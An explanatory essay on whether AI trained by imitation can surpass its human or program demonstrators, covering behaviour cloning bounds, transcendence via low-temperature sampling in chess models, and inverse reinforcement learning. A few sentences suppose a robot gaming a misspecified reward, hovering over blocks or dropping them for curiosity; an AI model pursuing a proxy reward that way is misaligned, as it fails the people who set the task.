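# Can an AI trained to imitate humans become better than humans?

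## The argument that imitation has a ceiling

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying recorded behaviour, usually that of people. Robots learn to grasp and pour this way, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out this way by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define the task as approximating the behaviour of one or more proficient agents from a dataset of their actions.

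Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say people are often confused about whether a program that imitates humans can become better than the people it copies. They answer that imitation is not generally meant to find better solutions than the expert's, and that the exceptions add some other mechanism. The reasoning behind this answer is short and mostly correct, but it depends on conditions that people tend to leave out when they repeat it.

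A woman driving home comes to the same crossroads every evening. On four evenings in five she turns right onto the ring road, and otherwise she turns left through the town. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so her policy here is 0.8 for right and 0.2 for left. She is the *teacher*, also called the demonstrator or expert in the literature. The *score* measures how well the evening went, for example from 0 to 100, with higher scores for getting home sooner. Right turns average 90 and left turns average 60, so her overall average is 84.

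Suppose a camera in the car records the teacher's driving. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised training on these recordings, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy until the policy gives high probability to the actions the teacher took. The recording from any one evening shows the turn she made but not the scores, and the 80/20 split emerges over many evenings.

### Where the objective leads

Write π(a | s) for the probability that a policy gives to action a in situation s. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that maximises

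average of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a).

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, writes this objective with a minus sign in front, so training minimises it. Older lecture slides from Stanford's CS 224R, *Imitation Learning*, have the same line.

At the crossroads, let q be the imitator's probability of turning right. The objective is then 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q). Its slope is zero where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), so q = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the objective is −0.500 there, compared with −0.545 at q = 0.9 and −0.693 at q = 0.5. Training therefore leads to the driver's habit rather than to the faster road, and an imitator with her habit averages 84.

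The same holds for any number of actions. A policy falls short of the best attainable value by the *KL divergence* from the teacher to that policy. This is the average extra surprise, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), of an observer who expects the policy's actions but sees the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations therefore minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, an equivalence that Li and Liu (2026) use in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*.

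With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, then, the best imitator makes each turn with the same probability as the teacher in every situation she visits. It also starts where she starts and is equally likely to meet the same traffic after each turn. Its evenings therefore have the same distribution as hers, and the same average score.

KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. At the crossroads, a policy that always turns right averages 90, six points more than the teacher. The divergence from this policy to the teacher is only log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, but the divergence from the teacher to the policy is infinite, because she sometimes turns left and the policy gives that turn zero probability. Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence from the teacher to the policy, so this policy gets the worst possible value of the training objective even though it drives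 better than the teacher.

### A bound with two sides

No real imitator matches its teacher exactly, so the useful statement is about imitators that come close. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, such as a drive, a game or an answer. The *total variation distance* between two policies' behaviour is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of episodes. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

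Suppose every episode e has a score S(e) between 0 and R. Let T(e) be the probability that the teacher produces e, and M(e) the probability that the imitator does. The difference between their expected scores is

sum over all e of [M(e) − T(e)] × S(e).

Dropping the episodes where the bracket is negative and replacing S(e) by R in the others gives the largest value this can take. That value is R times the extra probability the imitator gives to episodes it produces more often than the teacher does. This extra probability is the total variation distance, so the imitator's advantage is at most R × distance. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) uses the same step in a proof about how far a learner can fall behind an expert. Swapping M and T bounds the teacher's advantage in the same way, and *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states a bound of this kind with an absolute value,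 which covers both cases.

If R = 100 and the distance is 0.02, the imitator's expected score is within 2 points of the teacher's. Our driver averages 84, so a copy averages between 82 and 86. People normally want such a bound as reassurance that the copy won't be much worse than the teacher, but it also prevents the copy from being much better, ruling out an average of 87 as well as 81. More recordings of the same driver don't raise this limit, because they shrink the distance and bring the copy's average closer to 84.

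The bound is a worst case. An imitator gains the full 2 points only if all the shifted probability moves from episodes worth 0 to episodes worth 100. A policy of always turning right is at distance 0.2 from the driver, so the bound allows a gain of 20, but the actual gain is 6.

The bound can also be true but nearly useless. If an ordinary day is worth ten points but a rare episode, such as a profitable invention, can be worth a million, a distance of 0.02 allows a difference of 20,000 points. The ceiling is tight only when the range of scores is small compared with the differences one cares about.

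### What happens over long tasks

The 0.02 above refers to whole episodes, not individual steps. Over a long task, a small error rate per step produces a much larger error rate per episode. An imitator that departs from its teacher with probability 0.02 at each step, independently, will depart at least once in about 87% of hundred-step episodes.

One departure also makes the next more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a policy's own actions determine the situations it meets next, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same source. If an imitator learning to drive takes a wrong turn onto a street the teacher never drove, the recordings don't show what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Their bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length.

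The square arises because a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps to lose after each one. If an imitator has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers, it loses about 5 steps on average over a 100-step task and about 368 over a 1,000-step task. The task is ten times longer, but the loss is about 75 times greater. The Stanford slides include a result, now several years old, from a simulated task in which a robot grasps an object and passes it across. A policy that chose its movements in blocks, which left fewer separate decisions to get wrong, succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 0% without blocks.

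Theoretical work from 2024 cast doubt on whether the quadratic bound is unavoidable. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses, and the policy has no influence on the responses. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so maximising the log-probability of each action also fits the distribution over entire episodes. Likewise, the KL divergence between teacher and imitator over episodes is the sum of their divergences at each step. Total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.0008 nats over a whole episode guarantees a distance of at most 0.02, regardless of the episode's length. The number of demonstrations needed for a given closeness need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total score stays in a fixed range, the learner's class of policies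 contains the teacher's, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step.

The quadratic bound is two-sided, so in principle it left room for an imitator to do much better than its teacher on long tasks, as well as much worse. In practice nearly all of that room is for doing worse, because a car that has left its teacher's route doesn't usually find a faster one by accident. The newer theory removes much of the room on both sides, so it confirms the ceiling on long tasks as well as the floor.

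### The argument in steps

Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book on training language models, that an imitator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". The argument for this conclusion, with its premises, is as follows.

1. All the recorded behaviour comes from one teacher.
2. In every situation that the imitator meets, its probabilities for each action equal the teacher's.
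3. In use, the imitator draws its actions from those probabilities, and the score depends only on what happens in the episode.
4. Nothing except the recordings shapes the imitator's behaviour, in training or in use.
5. Therefore imitator and teacher produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, and their average scores are equal. If premise 2 holds only approximately, at distance d over whole episodes, the averages differ by at most R × d.

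The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, and premise 4 is the reason to expect those two to hold. However, each of the premises is false in some cases.

Most large datasets come from many teachers rather than one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Transcendence*. They assume that each question goes to a teacher picked at random, and that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy. The optimal policy under behaviour cloning is then the average of the teachers' distributions. Because an expected score is linear in the distribution, the imitator's score is the average of the teachers' scores, so at least one teacher does as well or better. They call it *transcendence* when a learner beats its best teacher, and prove that this cannot happen in their setting if the learner samples from its learned distribution without changing it.

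The argument's weak spot is its assumption that the teacher is chosen at random. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, since lawyers write about law more often than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's, and nine in ten of the recorded answers in each field come from its specialist. On a test that draws equally on both fields, each of them scores 50%. An imitator that reproduces the mixture of answers scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so it beats both teachers without any change to the objective or the sampling. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for an imitator to beat two teachers this way, a teacher's extra share of the data on a question must go together, on average, with that teacher's extra skill on it. The effect reverses when the people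 who write most about a subject know least about it.

Failures to imitate exactly mostly lower a model's score. Some training methods have the model predict a single steering angle and minimise the squared error. If the driver it imitates sometimes steers left and sometimes right, the best prediction is an angle in between, which leads into the kerb. Verma describes a language model trained on records of experts using a search engine. In many of them, the expert searched again when the results were thin, but in use the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

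A less obvious failure occurs when the learner lacks information that the teacher uses. Suppose our driver turns left only when the radio reports a jam on the ring road, and that on such evenings the ring road would score 40. She still averages 84. An imitator without a radio matches her most closely by turning left on a random fifth of evenings, which averages 76. Always turning right, which looked like the better policy before, now averages 80, less than she does. Removing a teacher's variation therefore helps only if that variation is noise rather than judgement.

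**Sampling as trained.** A policy can learn an 80/20 split and then act on a different one. Low-temperature sampling, a setting that concentrates choice on the most probable action, makes the original crossroads policy always go right, which raises its score from 84 to 90. The second half of the premise can fail too, if the score includes computing time. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that the teacher is often a slow algorithm that uses a lot of memory, and that a small network trained to copy it runs much faster. The copy can then outscore the teacher while making the same choices.

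**No other signal.** In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) studied three robot tasks, such as carrying a plate of loose tomatoes, at which unaided human operators succeeded in 0–10% of attempts. The researchers had a coding agent write guardrails, programs that block or soften commands likely to cause a failure, and revise them after each round of trials. With the guardrails on, operators succeeded in 70–90% of attempts. Policies trained to imitate that data succeeded in 60–70%, with the guardrails still filtering their commands.

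That is far above the unaided human, so by this comparison premise 4 is plainly false. But the training data came from humans with guardrails, and compared with them, the policy did no better than the argument predicts. A claim that a system "beat its teacher" is hard to assess without knowing which teacher is meant.

### Three ceilings, and three ways past them

The phrase "imitation ceiling" can refer to at least three levels of performance, which can differ when an AI has more than one teacher. Suppose it learns from two drivers, Anna and Ben, who commute along the same route, and each half of the route is worth up to 50 points. Anna earns 45 on the first half and 25 on the second, for a total of 70. Ben earns 20 and 40, for a total of 60. The *average teacher's* ceiling is 65, and the *best teacher's* is 70. The ceiling of *all teachers' skills combined*, which uses the best teacher for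 each situation, is 45 + 40 = 85.

An imitator can rise above these levels by *reweighting*, which means using strategies already in the data more or less often than the teacher did. A strategy here is a way of acting that we can tell apart from others by what it does. Copying Anna every day instead of half the time is reweighting, and it raises the average from 65 to 70. With a single erratic teacher, an imitator that reweights can also pass the best teacher's ceiling, as the driver who always turns right did.

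*Recombination* means combining parts that each occur in the data but never occur together. Anna's first half followed by Ben's second half is a trip that nobody made, and it reaches 85. Abreu and colleagues study a version of this with facts. One teacher knows the first link of a chain, another knows the second, and the test questions require both links.

An imitator can recombine its teachers' behaviour more easily than one might expect, but improving on their scores is harder. If it is given only its current position, and not which teacher's trip it is copying, it chooses between the teachers again at the halfway point. It then produces four trips equally often, worth 70, 60, 85 and 45. Their average is 65, the same as the teachers' average. The trips worth 85 and 45 are both new, and something still has to favour the better one. This could be a score, a checker that tells good outputs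 from bad, or the teachers' own habits if each mostly drives the half they know.

*Discovery* means finding a strategy that is neither in the data nor a combination of what is in it, such as crossing a bridge that neither Anna nor Ben ever crossed. Only discovery passes the combined ceiling. Li and Liu observe that if the demonstrations contain no positive evidence for a behaviour, the supervised objective provides no signal towards discovering it. But they add that the objective does not restrict where demonstrations come from. A search program or a stronger model may produce them. A student can then learn, by imitation alone, a strategy that no human ever used, but the discovery comes from whatever produced the data.

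Whether something counts as recombination or discovery depends on the size of the parts being considered. Every new proof is a recombination if the parts are letters, and a discovery if they are complete proofs. The distinction is informative only for parts of intermediate size, such as a proof method or an opening in Go, and people can reasonably disagree about which parts to count. Asking whether a model could have produced the behaviour before training doesn't help either, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and search. By that test, a behaviour can be new to the model but already present in the data, or the reverse, so claims of novelty need a stated point of comparison.

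## A robot that learns to stack blocks from a person

An imitator can match its teacher only if it is able to do what the teacher does. Robots often can't, because their arms are slower than ours or their sensors detect less than our senses do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the consequences in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. It discusses a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. A copycat is appealing because it would never do anything its user wouldn't. Christiano thought the idea was more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed, and he used the example of a robot that stacks blocks to explain why.

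A person shows the robot how to build a small pile of blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds each time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also drop them, and its failures look almost exactly like the person's. A user would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly rather than drop them. Christiano claims that under many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, the best imitator drops the blocks every time.

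### Which robot is the better imitator

We can check the claim by counting each attempt as a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person stacks fast with probability 0.95, never stacks slowly, and has a collapse with probability 0.05. Christiano compares a robot that always fails with one that always stacks slowly. The middle column below adds a robot that fails as often as the person and stacks slowly the rest of the time. We assume that slow stacking always works.

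| | Always fails | Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from the person | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| KL divergence from robot to person (nats) | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| KL divergence from person to robot (nats) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing in one attempt | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Piles completed | 0% | 95% | 100% |

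Total variation distance equals 1 minus the overlap between two probability distributions. The overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The collapse is the only outcome the person and the robots share. A robot that always fails overlaps with the person by 0.05, so its distance is 0.95, while a robot that never fails has no overlap and a distance of 1. That agrees with Christiano, but only just, because a robot that fails 5% of the time also has an overlap of 0.05, so failing more often than the person does not reduce the distance further.

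The KL divergence from robot to person averages over what the robot does. A robot that always fails is always doing something the person does one time in twenty, so its divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats. A robot that ever stacks slowly does something the person never does, so its divergence is infinite. By this measure, the robot that always fails is the better imitator.

Behaviour cloning uses the KL divergence in the other direction, from person to robot. The person mostly stacks fast, and every robot in the table gives that outcome zero probability, so all three divergences are infinite and don't rank the robots. Christiano gives a minimal KL divergence as one reason why always failing counts as best. He doesn't specify a direction, but the claim is true only from robot to person.

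Real policies rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so this helps behaviour cloning less than it seems to. If each robot's policy assigns at least one in a million to every outcome, including the fast stack it can't perform, the divergences from person to robot are 12.93 nats for always failing, 13.08 for failing 5% of the time and 13.62 for always stacking slowly. The fast stacks add the same large penalty to all three, so only the person's collapses separate them, and the robot that collapses most often gives those the highest probability. Christiano's ranking therefore holds again, though by a small margin.

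It also depends on treating 3 seconds and 10 seconds as entirely different outcomes. If the recordings show which block goes where but not how long it takes, slow and fast stacks count as the same outcome, and the robot can copy the person perfectly by stacking 95% of the time. A less drastic fix is to specify how different the outcomes are. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how much probability has to move between outcomes to turn one distribution into another, weighted by how different those outcomes are. Suppose a fast stack and a slow one differ by 1, and a stack of either kind differs from a collapse by 10. The robot's distance from the person is then 9.5 if it always fails, 1.45 if it always stacks slowly, and 0.95 if it fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly the rest.

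The best imitator is now the robot that completes 95% of its piles, the same share as the person. This change removes the absurd result and again limits the best imitator to the person's performance. Someone also had to choose the numbers 1 and 10, which required knowing that the pile matters more than the time, and the recordings don't contain that knowledge. It isn't obvious what a similar table of costs would look like for written answers to questions.

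Christiano's simpler answer to differences between bodies is to let the person operate the robot by remote control, so that the demonstrations contain only things the robot can do, such as stacking blocks slowly. But a learner can also fail to match its teacher for other reasons, for example because its network is too small, it has too little data, or its training gets stuck. Christiano later said he mostly had in mind a harder target, a person with AI assistants. In all these cases, the imitator may be so far from its teacher that the two-sided bound on their scores allows almost any difference between them.

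Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, replied that he didn't see why a good approximation to ideal prediction would go wrong. He argued that minimising the KL divergence from human to imitator is roughly Bayesian updating on what the human does, so the imitator should learn every human skill it is able to learn. He granted that it could fail as the block robot does if it had too few samples or the approximation was bad. He described the objection that we really want the robot to just solve the task as a wish for a more capable kind of safe AI, which would be better than imitation if it turned out to be safe.

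Cohen is right that the problem doesn't arise for learners that can represent the person's behaviour. His reply is less reassuring about the block robot, because the robot can copy only one thing the person does, which is dropping the blocks. Cohen and Christiano nearly agree on the last point, since Christiano himself recommends falling back on *maximisation*, which means choosing actions for their expected score, while hoping to avoid some of its dangers.

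### Copying a master, and copying someone who knows more

Exact imitation is hard even for a learner with no physical handicap, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He wrote that it is harder to build a program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from that of Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, than to build one that would beat him. He also pointed out that a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Christiano replied that he totally agreed and that for this reason nobody should rely on perfect imitation.

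A program needs good moves to win, and many positions have several. It can pass for Shuusaku only if it also shares his preferences among equally good moves and makes his mistakes about as often as he did.

An imitator can be worse than its teacher because imitation training doesn't make a learner that can't copy everything copy the important parts first. Suppose the teacher makes 100 moves in a game. Ninety-five are routine, and the other five are decisive choices between two plausible moves, which the teacher always gets right. An imitator that predicts the routine moves perfectly and guesses at the decisive ones has an average loss of only 0.035 nats per move. That looks like excellent training, but the imitator gets all five decisive moves right in only one game out of 32.

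A learner can also have all the skill it needs but lack something the teacher knows, like the driver's imitator that had no radio. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case called *poisoned doors*. In the version with four doors, the first door opens only with a fixed code and has a reward of 1 behind it. The other three open freely. One of them, different each time, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two each carry a penalty of 2.

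The teacher knows which door is good and always earns 2. An agent that doesn't know does best by learning the code, which earns it 1. But an agent that imitates the teacher never sees the teacher use the code. It sees the second, third and fourth doors opened equally often, so it picks one of them at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or −0.67 on average. It would have done better to open nothing, even though every demonstration in its data earned the maximum. With N doors the average is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows.

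Weihs and colleagues prove a general rule behind this. In any situation, an imitator with unlimited capacity learns the average of the teacher's policies over all the situations that look the same to the imitator. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and only the teacher can see which end. The teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so the imitator moves left or right with equal probability at every step until it sees an end. If each end is 20 steps away and the agent can see one step ahead, it can see an end after 19 steps by keeping to one direction. Moving at random takes an average of 361 steps, which is 19 squared.

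In experiments on the doors, imitation alone scored −0.59. Learning from reward alone scored 0, the reward for entering a wrong code. Methods that mixed or alternated the two averaged −0.17. Imitation is a bad start here because the agent first has to unlearn its habit of opening the free doors and then find the code by luck.

The paper's own method, ADVISOR, earned 1, which is half of what the teacher earns but the most an agent can earn without knowing which door is safe. ADVISOR trains an extra policy to predict the teacher's action from what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where that prediction is close to the teacher's choice, and elsewhere learns from a reward that the demonstrations don't contain.

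A more expert teacher doesn't always help. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, Weihs and colleagues trained students on teachers that could see different distances, and a student did best with a teacher whose view was closest to its own. A teacher that can't see far has to search for the goal, and a student with the same limit can learn from watching it search.

### Inferring what the teacher wanted

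Christiano's solution to the block problem is to work out what the person was trying to achieve, then have the robot achieve it by its own means. The first step uses *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward, a number that measures how good each outcome is. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour it observes. The robot then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the inferred reward.

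*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) credits Ng and Russell's work in 2000 with changing the aim from copying actions to inferring the reward behind them.

One common version assumes that people are imperfect and that the probability of an outcome is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The person stacks the blocks 19 times as often as they drop them, so the reward for a standing pile must exceed the reward for a collapse by ln 19, or about 2.9. A robot that maximises this reward completes 100% of its piles, compared with the person's 95%, so it is more reliable than its teacher. However, it is slower. If the person's failures take 3 seconds, as their successes do, the person builds 19 piles a minute and the robot builds 6.

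As with the driver's left turns, this assumes the 5% are slips. If the person sometimes knocked the pile over on purpose, to amuse a child, the robot would leave that out as well.

The robot stacks slowly only if its designers also assume that the reward depends on the pile and not on the time taken. The recordings contain no slow attempts, so they don't show how much the person would mind waiting. If the designers let the reward depend on speed, a reward for finishing in 3 seconds fits the data just as well, and a robot that maximises it will hurry and drop the blocks. A reward of zero for everything also fits any recording, because then no behaviour is better than any other. Every method of this kind therefore needs a rule from outside the data for choosing among the rewards that fit.

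Some versions can't outperform the teacher even in principle. A popular approach looks for a policy that scores about as well as the teacher under every reward in a large class. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, note that in earlier theoretical work of this type, the optimal policy is the teacher's own. This is because the class contains the negative of each reward. If the robot is better than the teacher at stacking blocks, it scores worse under the reward for knocking the stacks down, and the method counts that as an error.

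One way to help a robot outperform its demonstrators is to have someone rank the demonstrations, as Brown and colleagues did in 2019. The ranking adds information about what counts as improvement. Suppose people are recorded building piles of one, two and three blocks, and a judge ranks the taller piles higher. Training looks for a reward that gives the better recording in each pair a higher total. A reward of one point per block does this, and a robot that maximises it may build a pile of five, which nobody in the recordings managed.

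The robot can also learn the wrong reward from the ranking. Taller piles take longer to build, so a reward of one point per second spent near the blocks would produce the same ranking as a reward for height. The two rewards lead to different behaviour only when the robot starts to maximise them, and a robot rewarded for time would hover over the table and never finish. As a learner goes further beyond the demonstrations, they become less useful for checking whether it is still doing the intended task.

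### Recent systems that beat their demonstrators

Work from 2025 and 2026 relies less on inferring a complete goal from demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the learner the task's true reward from the start and use the expert for guidance. The learner sees only the sequence of situations the expert passed through, not the expert's actions. It explores to work out which of its own actions would lead from one situation to the next. It keeps comparing the quality of the expert's guidance with its own performance, and stops following the expert when it estimates that it would do better alone.

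An extension of the method covers a case much like the block robot's, where the expert and the learner have different sets of actions. The learner checks whether it can reproduce a given step. If it can't, it looks for another route to a situation the expert reached later. A slow robot using this method could treat the person's half-built piles as waypoints and move between them at its own pace.

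Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report returns up to 130% higher than those of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from reward without an expert. When the expert and learner had mismatched actions, their method learned up to 64% faster than the alternatives. These figures are best cases, and they compare the method with other learners, so they don't measure how far it surpassed its teacher. The reward is what makes surpassing the teacher possible. The method doesn't infer a goal, so it can't infer the wrong one, but it does assume that the expert and learner have the same goal. An expert with a different goal would mislead the learner until the learner's own results gave it reason to stop following the expert.

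Zhao and colleagues withhold the true reward. Their method, ILDE, learned six Atari video games without using the game score in training. For demonstrations it had a tenth of what an expert played before losing its first life. In place of the score it received three substitute rewards:

- for play that a second network couldn't distinguish from the expert's
- for curiosity, meaning transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly
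- for reaching screens unlike the others in its recent play

ILDE scored higher than the expert in all six games and averaged 5.33 times the expert's score. The ratio varied widely between games, from 11.3 in *Qbert* to 1.13 in *StarGunner*. In both games, the standard deviation across ten training runs was larger than the mean, so a few very good runs account for much of the gain. The expert was another program, which had trained on the true score for 10 million steps, so the results don't show anything about passing human players.

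Zhao and colleagues also removed the rewards one at a time, and the results make it fairly clear that the gain came from curiosity. Without the reward for resembling the expert, the learner still averaged 4.71 times the expert's score. Without the reward for curiosity, it reached only 0.64 times the expert's score, and an older method that used only resemblance reached 0.37 times. The demonstrations mattered mainly as a record of what was already familiar.

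Curiosity works in these games because a player who survives and advances keeps seeing new things, and the score tends to rise along the way. Zhao and colleagues say that their method assumes this. On simulated control tasks, where novelty is a poorer guide, the advantage over other methods was smaller, and on a walking task ILDE scored 998 against 997 for an earlier curiosity-based method. Curiosity could make the block robot worse at stacking, because a finished pile looks much the same every time, while a collapsing pile scatters the blocks differently at each attempt. A robot rewarded for surprises could therefore learn to keep dropping the blocks.

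Song and colleagues, whose robots carried plates of tomatoes, used the remote control that Christiano recommends. Their operators wore a virtual-reality headset and steered the robot's arms, so they recorded only movements the robot could make. This solved the problem of different bodies, but it made the operators very poor teachers until they had guardrails. A guardrail against a mistake doesn't require a successful demonstration, because an operator who can't carry the plate can still explain what goes wrong, for instance that it tips when one arm is higher than the other.

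Their comparisons separate the effect of the training data from the effect of running the robot with guardrails. The best policies, which learned from both successful and failed guarded attempts, succeeded 70% of the time at carrying the plate, 60% at standing a marker upright and 60% at pouring wine. With the guardrails off, those rates fell to 0%, 40% and 40%. Policies trained on unguarded demonstrations reached only 20%, 20% and 0% even with the guardrails on. So the robot needed the better data, and on the plate task, at least, its policy hadn't learned what the guardrails enforced.

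Each of these figures comes from ten trials. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%, so the rise from 0% to 70% is convincing, but smaller differences are not. With the guardrails on, policies that learned from successes alone reached 60%, 50% and 40%, one or two fewer successes per task than the policies that also learned from failures. Song and colleagues suggest that partly constrained failures still contain useful movements. That is plausible, and it would mean failed attempts can be put to better use than the block robot puts them, but thirty trials are too few to confirm it.

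The guardrails can be wrong about the task, just as an inferred reward can. In use, they read only the robot's joint positions and movements, so they can't detect a tomato that has started to roll. The first rules for the marker task limited the arms' speed so tightly that they hindered the operator, and the coding agent that wrote the rules had to loosen them. Later it added a separate phase for letting go, in which the gripper holds still while its fingers open. For pouring wine, the first two versions of the rules produced no successes in twenty attempts, while rules written by human experts produced six in ten. The third version produced nine in ten. The agent found its mistakes because the robot could try again and everyone could see whether the wine ended up in the glass.

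## A chess model trained on weaker players' games

The robots that beat their demonstrators all had some extra source of information, such as a reward, a ranking or a set of guardrails. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models that beat the best players in their training data without any of these. They changed only the sampling temperature. The 2024 experiment used models that are tiny by current standards, but it tests the ceiling argument very directly because chess ratings put the models and the players they imitate on the same scale.

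The data consisted of about a billion games that people played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023. Lichess gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. Zhang and colleagues trained one model only on games by weak amateurs, rated 1000 or lower, and others on games by players rated up to 1300 and up to 1500.

Each model had 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It trained without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The record included the result, but only after the last move, so the model couldn't use it to choose moves. Each model's strength was measured in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three settings rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move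 in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always takes its most probable option, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent can expect about 95% of the points in a match, and one rated 200 points higher about 76%. At a temperature of 1, where a model samples from the distribution it learned, neither model passed its cap. The model with a cap of 1500 didn't pass it even at low temperature.

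These ratings are approximate. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the first model nearer to 1450, and they calculated Stockfish's ratings from games against other programs rather than people. But these problems seem very unlikely to cause an error of 450 points, so the first model almost certainly played better than the strongest player it was trained on.

### Low temperature as a vote

We saw that an imitator can't beat its best teacher if it samples from its teachers' average distribution, but lowering the temperature changes that distribution after training. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

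Suppose that in a position the right move has probability 0.4 and six different errors have probability 0.1 each. At T = 0.5 the rule squares each probability, giving 0.16 for the right move and 0.01 for each error. The right move's share is then 0.16/0.22, or about 73%. The table compares this with a case where all the players who err make the same mistake, so one wrong move has probability 0.6.

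| Temperature | Chance of the right move, six different errors | Chance of the right move, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 43% |
| 1 (as trained) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The average distribution is like a vote in which each player votes for moves in proportion to how often they would play them. At low temperature, the model plays the move with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but a move only needs more votes than any other single move, and 40% is enough if the errors are scattered. If the players share a misconception and a wrong move gets the most votes, lowering the temperature turns a model that is right 40% of the time in that position into one that is always wrong there.

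The paper proves that a policy that always takes the most probable action, the one that wins the vote, beats the best teacher if and only if sampling at every temperature below some threshold does too. (The paper's formula applies temperature slightly differently from the usual rule, but both approach always choosing the most probable action as the temperature falls to zero.) The remaining question is when the moves that win the vote are better than the best teacher's.

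One such case is a single player who knows the right move but sometimes plays at random. The player still makes the right move most often, so an imitator that always picks the most common move avoids the random mistakes, just as the driver's copy always turns right.

In a second case, ten specialists each play perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and choose at random among 20 legal moves in the rest. Each finds the right move 14.5% of the time. In any position, the right move gets 14.5% of the votes, from that position's specialist and the others' lucky guesses, while each wrong move gets 4.5%, so the majority vote is right every time.

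The move with the highest average probability across players can be one that no player favours. Suppose one player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise loses the queen, and another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise loses a rook. Each player's most common move is a blunder, but averaging the two gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%.

### Where the gain came from, and why it stopped

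To find out which moves improved, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model with a cap of 1000 played against the weakest Stockfish setting. In each position, they compared the model's move at temperature 0.001 with 100 moves sampled from it at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the model's chance of winning after each move.

That chance averaged 37.8% at temperature 1, 38.8% at 0.75 and 40.0% at 0.001. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions but added more than five points in a few. This pattern fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably until one of them leaves a queen where the opponent can take it, and different players do this in different positions, so the vote removes the blunders.

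The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so even at its best the model missed the top move in about seven out of ten positions. Among so many weak players, somebody would probably find the best move in almost any common position, so their combined skills set a ceiling far above 1500. The model became better than the best player it learned from but stayed far below that ceiling.

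To explain why the third model failed, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Better players would then share more of their errors. In support of this, the researchers found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating caps.

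That explanation is plausible, but I would not call it established. A small network that plays without a board may be unable to play better than about 1500, whatever games it is trained on. That would also explain why two models with different caps both stopped near 1500 and the third couldn't get past it. Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

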